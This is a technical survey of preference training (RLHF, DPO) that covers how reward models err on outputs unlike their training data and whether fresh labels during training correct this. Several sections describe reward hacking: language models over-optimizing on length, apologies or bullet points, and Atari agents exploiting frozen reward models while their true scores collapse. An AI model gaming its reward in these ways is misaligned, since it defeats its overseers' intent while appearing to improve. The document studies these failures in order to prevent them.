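# Online and Offline Preference Learning and Reward-Model Error Outside the Training Distribution

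## Preference training and the meanings of online

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a model on human judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can specify one, such as summarising a text fairly, writing a helpful reply or making a simulated robot do a backflip. Labellers compare outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the first model then trains to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to deep neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. Labellers gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach the backflip.

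Researchers later applied the method to language models, and ChatGPT made it famous. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of post-training, which also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference training handles qualities that a program can't check, such as style.

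The reward model is the weak point because it usually learns from outputs that the language model produced before training, and training changes the outputs. One obvious remedy is to ask people to judge the new outputs as they appear. It is harder than it should be to find out how much this helps, partly because researchers use the word "online" for two different things.

### One round of training

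In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it is the probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Preference training starts from a reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is normally a pretrained model that has been trained further on examples of good responses (supervised fine-tuning).

In the simplest setup, the reference policy generates two responses to each prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. That choice is recorded as a preference label. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, instead drew their summaries of Reddit posts from several sources, including earlier and current policies and the posters' own summaries. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four candidates at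 a time, so that they read the prompt once for all four. The researchers asked for choices because people in early experiments had trouble giving consistent numerical scores.

The next step turns choices into scores. A reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices:

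$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the labeller prefers $y_1$, $s_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $s_2 = r(x,y_2)$ are the scores of the two responses, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two has an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap between the scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

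Fitting the reward model means minimizing the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of labelled pairs, $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. If the reward model gives 88% to the choice the labeller in fact made, that pair costs 0.13; if it gives 12%, the cost is 2.1. The average runs over pairs in $D$ and nothing else. For responses unlike those in $D$, the score is whatever the network happens to extrapolate.

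Last comes the policy. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

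The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))]$, which measures in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. Use of the penalty varies a good deal. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set the coefficient at 0.001 and suspected they could have dropped the penalty altogether.

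### The optimum, and what a wrong score does to it

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The partition function $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective for each prompt is $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference policy with every response reweighted by the exponential of its score.

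That exponential magnifies errors in the reward model. Suppose the model overrates one response by an amount $\delta$. At the optimum, the error multiplies the odds of that response against any correctly scored one by $\exp(\delta/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an error of half a point, the factor is about 148. Real training runs stop well short of the optimum, so this is a limiting value rather than a forecast. But they still shift probability towards high-scoring responses, whether or not a labeller would agree with the scores.

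Such errors are to be expected because the reward model has to generalize from scarce feedback, which leads to wrong rewards on inputs absent from training (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*). These out-of-distribution errors, meaning errors on responses unlike the training data, matter more than they would if the policy met such responses at random, because training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model wrongly scores high. Past some point, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimization.

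Bai and colleagues ran into a mild case when many of their earlier policies answered anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated advice to seek therapy or professional help. They attributed this to over-optimizing for harmlessness. Such a failure is irritating and easy to see. Stiennon and colleagues make the same point about a summarizer that invents facts, and expect mistakes to become subtler and more dangerous as AI systems take on more important work. The worry for alignment is that a policy will learn to get a high score from the reward model in a way its overseers would reject if they noticed it.

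### Direct preference optimization

Training a separate reward model and then sampling from the policy thousands of times is expensive. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both steps by reading the formula for the optimum backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

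Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over all possible texts. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, so it cancels. Writing $\pi_\theta$ for the policy in training, with parameters $\theta$, the reward model's loss turns into a loss on the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

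This is the earlier cross-entropy loss with the reward model's score replaced by the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that has become ten times as likely since the start of training has an implicit reward of 0.23. The reward is negative for a response that has become less likely. In this sense the policy is its own reward model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with most weight on pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly.

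DPO made preference training much easier to try, and Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with it or its variants. But its implicit reward is learned from the same finite set of pairs that a separate reward model would be, so it can be just as wrong about responses unlike those in the pairs.

### Three arrangements

Training set-ups differ in where the policy's training responses come from and in where the preference labels come from. Three combinations matter here.

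| Arrangement | Responses the policy trains on | Preference labels | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Fixed before training | Fixed | Ordinary DPO |
| (b) | On-policy: sampled from the current policy and scored by a frozen reward model | Fixed | One-round RLHF |
| (c) | On-policy | Fresh: collected during training on responses from the current or a recent policy | The original loop of Christiano and colleagues |

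Compared with (a), (b) adds only new text, while (c) also adds new human judgement. In Christiano and colleagues' system, the agent kept acting while people compared short clips of its behaviour and the reward model was refitted to all the comparisons so far. Other projects use iterated training, in which they collect fresh labels in large batches and retrain between batches.

The labeller in (c) can be a person or an AI judge, but the label must add a judgement that the reward model did not already contain. In simulations, a much larger reward model often stands in for the human so that researchers can measure true quality. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) built theirs on Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the responses of a far smaller Gemma model. The recipe that Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) call "online iterative RLHF" in *RLHF Workflow* is a borderline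 case. Because open-source groups can seldom afford ongoing human feedback, it replaces the labellers with a preference model built beforehand from open datasets. The procedure looks like (c) but contains only the human information of (b).

### One word for two things

Ziegler and colleagues used "online" only for (c) and called one-round RLHF, arrangement (b), "offline data collection". *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) makes the same distinction, calling an algorithm online if it can keep querying the source of preferences during training and offline if it cannot.

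Other papers draw the line between online and offline differently. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) use "online" for (b), where the policy samples new responses but the model that ranks them has learned from the same pairs as the offline method. *Humanline* (2025) also counts a learned reward model's scores as online feedback. Asghari and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, as Tang and colleagues did, instead call a form of (b) "offline RLHF". Their method collects labels on the starting policy's responses, fits one reward model, and then optimizes the policy on responses it samples as it goes.

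Some uses of the terms are odder. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending large batches of comparisons to labellers and retraining on all the data collected so far. This is a form of (c), but they called it "the offline setting". Bai and colleagues called a similar procedure, with roughly weekly updates, "iterated online RLHF". They noted that their use of "online" was unconventional because they trained a new model at each iteration instead of continuing to train the old one.

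Attempts to clarify the vocabulary have mostly concerned the responses. *BPO* (2024) calls a method online if it trains on samples from intermediate versions of the policy, and on-policy only if the samples always come from the current version. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the origin of the responses (on-policy or off-policy) from whether the dataset is fixed (offline or online). These distinctions are useful, but the survey's on-policy category includes both reward-model scores and new preference judgements, so (b) and (c) are still grouped together.

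### Why (b) against (a) does not settle (c) against (b)

If one-round RLHF beats ordinary DPO on some task, the cause cannot be more information about human preferences, because both methods learned from the same labels. Tang and colleagues raise this point. An advantage for online training is unsurprising in most reinforcement learning, where an agent receives true rewards by interacting with its environment. In RLHF, however, only a reward model trained on the old pairs scores the extra samples. A gap is even more surprising given the derivation of DPO, which shows that the two methods share an optimum under its assumptions. Any difference in practice must therefore come from finite data, the networks or the path that optimization takes.

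Comparing (c) with (b) tests whether the reward model's errors on the policy's new responses shrink once labellers have judged some of them. Under (b) the reward model is frozen, so its error on any given response stays the same however many samples are drawn. A win for (b) over (a) therefore does not show whether fresh labels would help. They could help a great deal if the policy now produces responses that the reward model scores wrongly, or not at all if those scores were already good. Ziegler and colleagues saw something close to both, since fresh labels mattered for summarization but made little difference on simpler style tasks. Comparing (c) directly with (a) does not isolate the effect of fresh labels, because the responses and the labels change together.

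This confusion appears in the literature. Asghari and colleagues, who study fresh labels, cite Tang and colleagues as evidence that online methods have a clear advantage over offline ones. But Tang and colleagues' "online" method is much closer to the baseline that Asghari and colleagues call offline, which already samples on-policy while it optimizes the policy. The citation therefore supports on-policy sampling, while evidence for fresh labels has to come from experiments that change the labels.

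## Why reward models fail outside their training data

Fresh labels can help only where the reward model scores the policy's new responses wrongly. Developers normally look for such errors by testing the reward model on labelled pairs that they held out from its training data. A reward model can do almost perfectly on this test and still ruin the policy, because the held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, while the policy's later responses may be unlike both.

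### How optimization finds the errors

Held-out accuracy weights each mistake by how often it occurs in the test pairs. If those pairs come from the reference policy, a mistake about a response that policy writes once in a thousand attempts barely changes the accuracy. Training weights mistakes differently. The optimal policy reweights responses by the exponential of their scores, so a rare response with a very high score can become more likely than a common one with a moderate score. Training therefore makes overrated responses more common, while rare responses that the reward model underrates stay rare.

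Take a prompt with three possible responses:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.60 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Labellers have compared A and B, and the reward model scores both correctly. Nobody has labelled C, which is the worst of the three, and the network happens to extrapolate to a 4. The best policy under the KL-penalized objective then depends on the strength of the penalty, $\beta$:

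| Policy | Share of B | Share of C | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 62% | 3% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 45% | 46% | 2.28 | −0.46 | 2.68 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.2% | 99.7% | 3.99 | −1.99 | 6.87 |

At $\beta = 1$, training works roughly as intended, moving the policy from A towards B while adding a little C. Halving the penalty makes the policy worse than it was before training, and halving it again leaves almost nothing but C. The learned reward, which is the only one of the two rewards a developer can see, rises with each row of the table.

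This reward model picks the better response in 99.6% of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference policy, but in only 14% of pairs drawn from the $\beta = 0.5$ policy. A held-out test on pairs from the reference policy would not reveal this failure.

Labelling more responses from the reference policy is an inefficient way to find the reward model's error on C, because a sample of 200 misses C with probability 0.82. The $\beta = 0.5$ policy produces C almost half the time, so a labeller will probably see it within a handful of responses. If labelling C lowers its score to its true value of −2, retraining at $\beta = 0.5$ gives a policy with a true reward of 0.83, higher than any in the table. The basic case for collecting fresh labels on the trained policy's responses is that training makes overrated responses more common, so labellers can find them more easily.

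A low held-out error does not rule out such cases. If C were ten times rarer, it would contribute about a tenth as much to the average error, but at $\beta = 0.5$, overrating it by a further $\beta \ln 10 \approx 1.15$ points would bring its share of the optimum back to 46%. However low a developer sets the limit on average error, some reward model will meet it and still have a bad optimum.

The example is unrealistic in that its formula jumps straight to the optimum. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, and a real policy might never write C by chance. But real responses differ by degrees, so training can shift the policy in small steps. If longer answers score higher, a policy can drift from 200 words to 250 and then to 300, with a better score at each step, and end up writing texts that it would almost never have produced at the start.

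### Noise, missing data and misleading features

The reason for a wrong score matters because it determines which labels would correct it. The most familiar reason is noise. Labellers disagree and slip, and a reward model fitted to a finite number of their choices inherits some of the randomness. Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI worked out what happens if this is the only problem, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Let the learned score be the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Then the average true reward of responses with score $s$ is

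$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, a response with a score of 4 has a true reward of 2 on average. Responses with higher scores are still better on average, so this kind of noise explains why a policy's true reward falls short of its score, but not why the policy gets worse as its score rises.

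For a reward model to fail outside its training data, its errors have to grow on the outputs that the policy moves toward during training. One cause is a lack of data on those outputs, and the direct remedy is to collect labels for them.

A misleading feature is harder to remove. Suppose A is 100 words long, B is 200, and C is 500, most of it repetition. A reward model that gives one point for every 100 words beyond the first hundred will score them 0, 1 and 4, as in the example. It ranks A and B correctly for the wrong reason, and more comparisons of A with B would only reinforce the rule. Someone has to label a response that is long and bad to separate length from quality.

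Gao and colleagues describe two ways in which length can mislead a reward model. Longer answers may be better within the range of the training data but not beyond it. Alternatively, length may never have mattered and only correlated with something that did, such as how informative an answer was. In other experiments, they saw optimized policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

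Length is still a common source of reward-model error. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that training against a reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to raise scores by making outputs longer, while lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Other features can also cause errors. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Correcting for a known feature does not necessarily solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studies DPO and related methods, found that adding a length correction to the training objective did not relieve over-optimization and may have made it worse.

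In practice, missing data and misleading features tend to occur together, because where the reward model has no labels, it extrapolates from features that predicted the labels elsewhere.

### Gao and colleagues' curves

The work of Gao and colleagues is still the standard measurement of how quality rises and then falls as optimization against a reward model increases. Fitting curves takes many precise measurements, which would have cost too much with human labellers, so they replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimized against the proxies, and measured the quality of the results with the gold model.

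They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-$n$ can over-optimize too. In the three-response example, the best of 10 has an expected true reward of 0.96, but the best of 1,000 is C nearly two times in three, and the expected true reward falls to −0.90. The distance from the starting policy follows from $n$ alone:

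$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method (the paper calls them $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but $\beta$ is the penalty here). In both formulas, $a$ controls the early rise and $b$ the later fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero, meaning no improvement over the starting policy, at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

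The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support near the origin, where it implies an infinitely steep rise, and the researchers doubted that it holds there.

Larger reward models did better. With the number of labels held fixed, the constants changed smoothly with the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fit every size, while $b$ shrank as the reward model grew, so the policy could move further from its starting point before its quality peaked. Gao and colleagues interpret $b$ mainly as a measure of failure outside the training distribution, and its decline as growing robustness. That interpretation is plausible, since noise of the kind described above can't make the curve turn down,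 but the fits do not identify the cause.

More labels also gave higher peaks and less over-optimization, though the constants did not follow as neat a pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once did not change the gold score, but training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

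A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy therefore did not exploit the reward model faster in these experiments, though they compared only two sizes. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a limit of, say, 10 nats restricts reinforcement learning much more than best-of-$n$.

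The curves describe one round of training against a frozen reward model, although Gao and colleagues also extrapolate them to repeated rounds of labelling. They leave out any difference between the labels and what people want, because the gold model's judgement is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues warned that the simulation might not apply in real settings, for instance because different reward models make correlated errors.

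### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also occurs outside the original set-up. The 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern when the reward comes from grading responses against a written list of criteria, so spelling out the criteria evidently doesn't remove the problem. In a medical task, the proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score kept rising to 72%, but by step 600 the policy's gold score had fallen below its earlier level. In a science task, the gold score dropped 22 points from its peak.

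The main revision concerns how the achievable reward grows with the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ could reach with each proxy. This peak grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and only the results for the larger proxies distinguished the two forms. Under a law proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of labels from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%.

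The theory behind this law treats training as picking the best of many responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected maximum of $m$ such draws exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, the labels can't support a gain much above $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$. A separate argument shows that a policy within $K$ nats of the reference can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which accounts for the square root of KL in the earlier curves. The smaller limit binds:

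$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one invites over-optimization.

Two features of the model limit how well it explains out-of-distribution error. A response that appears in no comparison has an expected value exactly equal to the average, so the theory caps the gain but does not predict the sharp drop that C causes. The theory also assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. That assumption fits a dataset collected in advance but excludes labels aimed at whatever the current policy has learned to produce, and Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work. Steeply diminishing returns are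 therefore established for fixed labels, but whether they also occur with fresh labels is unknown. The experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates the KL-penalized optimum, rather than training a policy.

### Whether accuracy predicts a good policy

Developers choosing a reward model usually consult a benchmark that measures how often each model picks the better response on a fixed set of prompts. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the best reward models, scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, were negatively correlated with results after training.

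Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built that benchmark's successor, *RewardBench 2*, from 1,865 mostly new prompts, most of which have one good response and three bad ones. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from the same policy, and the quality of the choices had a correlation of 0.87 with benchmark scores. They then used 17 reward models to train that policy with PPO. In this test, benchmark scores identified poor reward models but were of little use for comparing the rest. Reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some with high scores hardly improved the policy.

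The failures occurred when the reward model had started from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts than PPO used. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. The contrast with best-of-16 makes sense given the formula above, which puts best-of-16 only 1.8 nats from the policy. At that distance, the reward model mostly ranks ordinary responses, much as it does in the benchmark. PPO can move the policy further, toward whatever responses the reward model scores highly.

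*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. *R-Align* used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

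The difference was in the reasons for the verdicts. In the paper's example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The reward model correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but it does so because that reply has bullet points. As with the length rule, the ranking is right, but a policy that learns from it will write bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reward models' stated reasons with reference explanations. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across the reward models they tested, accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy, while the share of cases with both the right verdict and a sound reason had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96.

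Those figures probably exaggerate the contrast. The study covered only a handful of reward models, and the researchers had themselves trained several of them to give better reasons. Accuracy on the plotted benchmark ranged only from about 73% to 76%, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. The matched pair is better evidence because it shows that reward models with equal accuracy can lead to opposite outcomes.

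Other recent studies change the test data instead of training a policy. *RMGAP* (2026) pairs responses in different styles with prompts that call for one style or another, so a reward model can't do well by always favouring the same kind of answer. Five well-known open reward models got 63% to 70% of pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 68%. It had topped the RewardBench 2 table with 84%, where guessing among four responses would get about 25%.

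Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. They focused on strong models that learn from a weaker model's labels. On held-out data from the same dataset, models trained with the standard method fell 1.0 percentage point short of a ceiling set by correct labels; on other datasets, they fell 6.4 points short. The weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points, so most of the loss would have occurred even with perfect labels. However, the datasets differ in prompts, writing style and labelling rules all at once, so the results don't show which difference caused the loss. They also don't show what would happen under optimization, which moves responses towards high scores and not just towards another dataset.

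Another limit of accuracy is that it depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also needs gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses a policy is likely to produce, training is slow however accurate the order is. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this lower bound by 10. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore improve a policy less than a flawed one does in the same amount of training. However, the accurate model only wastes computing time, while the flawed one may make the policy worse if training goes on long enough.

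Their experiments are more directly relevant to out-of-distribution error. They treated one reward model as the ground truth and trained five others on preference pairs. The five differed only in how their training data mixed pairs of the starting policy's own responses with pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose responses came from elsewhere.

| Share of prompts with pairs from the starting policy | Accuracy on the starting policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Variance of scores |
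|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

A benchmark built from UltraFeedback would rank the reward model in the bottom row first. On the responses the policy writes, that model is the least accurate of the five, and its scores differ least from one response to another. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind, accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own, were poor for training policies and tended to cause over-optimization. All five were trained on labels for responses written before policy training began. The experiment therefore shows that the source of the labelled responses matters, but it doesn't test what happens when labelling continues as the policy changes.

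## Experiments with fresh labels during training

Razin and colleagues found that labelling a policy's own responses produces a better reward model, but the policy keeps changing after those labels are collected. To test fresh labels, researchers have to keep labelling responses as the policy changes, and compare the result with a run that used the same number of labels at the start. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "online RLHF" for continued labelling of this kind, which Ziegler and colleagues did.

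Comparing online with offline learning is expensive because each online run needs new labels for the responses it produces, while a fixed dataset can be reused for any number of runs. Two early studies reduced the expense by having a program do most of the labelling.

### Synthetic labels in games and simulated robots

Atari games and simulated robotics tasks have a true reward, such as the game score. Researchers can hide this reward from the agent and use it to generate labels. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a "synthetic oracle" compared two clips of behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one that had earned more true reward. The oracle makes no mistakes, so labelling errors can't explain a bad result.

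Their system normally collected labels throughout training. On the robotics tasks, a quarter of the labels came from an untrained policy and the rest arrived at a declining rate as the agent learned. On Atari, 500 labels came from the untrained policy. The researchers also ran a version with "no online queries", in which they collected every label at the beginning of training. For each robotics task, they used 700 labels and averaged the results of five runs. For each Atari game, they used 5,500 labels and averaged three runs.

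Christiano and colleagues say the fixed-label version performed poorly, though they report the results only as learning curves. In their best-known example, Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. It kept the ball in play indefinitely, repeating the same sequence of moves. They explain that the situations the agent meets change as it learns, so the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and that maximizing this part can produce bizarre behaviour.

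According to an appendix, the fixed-label runs in the Atari experiment apparently had 5,000 labels instead of 5,500. That can't account for the Pong result, since the normal system came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong with only 3,300. A more serious limitation is that the fixed labels came from clips of an untrained network, which presses buttons more or less at random. In Pong, such a player loses nearly every point, so its clips probably teach a reward model that losing points is bad and very little about scoring. This makes the experiment close to a worst case for fixed labels. A language model that has been through supervised fine-tuning already writes sensible responses, so labels on them are a much better guide to the responses it writes later in training.

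In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games, first by having them imitate recordings of an expert player and then against a reward model learned from preferences. Training ran for 500 iterations of 100,000 steps. The reward model was frozen during each iteration and updated after it. The full schedule, described in the paper's appendices, used 6,800 labels. The first 500 came before the main training began, and about half of the rest came in its first quarter.

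The researchers then took the final reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch, without updating the reward model further. This agent had an advantage over the original one because its reward model had already learned from all 6,800 labels, including many on skilled play, whereas the original agent began with a rough reward model that improved during training.

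The agent trained with a frozen reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents in the normal runs, where labelling continued during training. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The predicted reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly rewarded. Ibarz and colleagues saw a milder version in their normal runs, where the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. They found persistent reward hacking, meaning lasting exploitation of errors in the reward, only when the reward model was frozen. In the normal runs, new labels could correct the reward model once a bad behaviour became common.

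Reward models trained on synthetic labels mostly tracked the true score well over 1,000 steps, a little over a minute of play, but less closely over 25 steps, the length of a labelled clip. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploitation to badly timed rewards, which an agent can benefit from in some games. A reward model can therefore be roughly right about how well a game is going and still give rewards at the wrong moments. The original agent either had not exploited these errors or had stopped once new labels corrected the reward model, but a second agent that learned by a different path did exploit them.

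So coverage, meaning labels on the behaviour of a good policy, was not enough. The frozen reward models had been trained on plenty of good play, but they lacked labels on bad play that they scored highly, and nobody can collect those labels until an agent produces such play.

Two things weaken the result a little. The three games where training collapsed were also the three that the researchers had added because exploration in them is especially hard, so they may not be typical even of Atari games. And besides using new labels, the normal runs changed their reward models 500 times, which gives an agent less time to perfect any one exploit, regardless of the new labels. Retraining without new labels would have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of changing the reward model.

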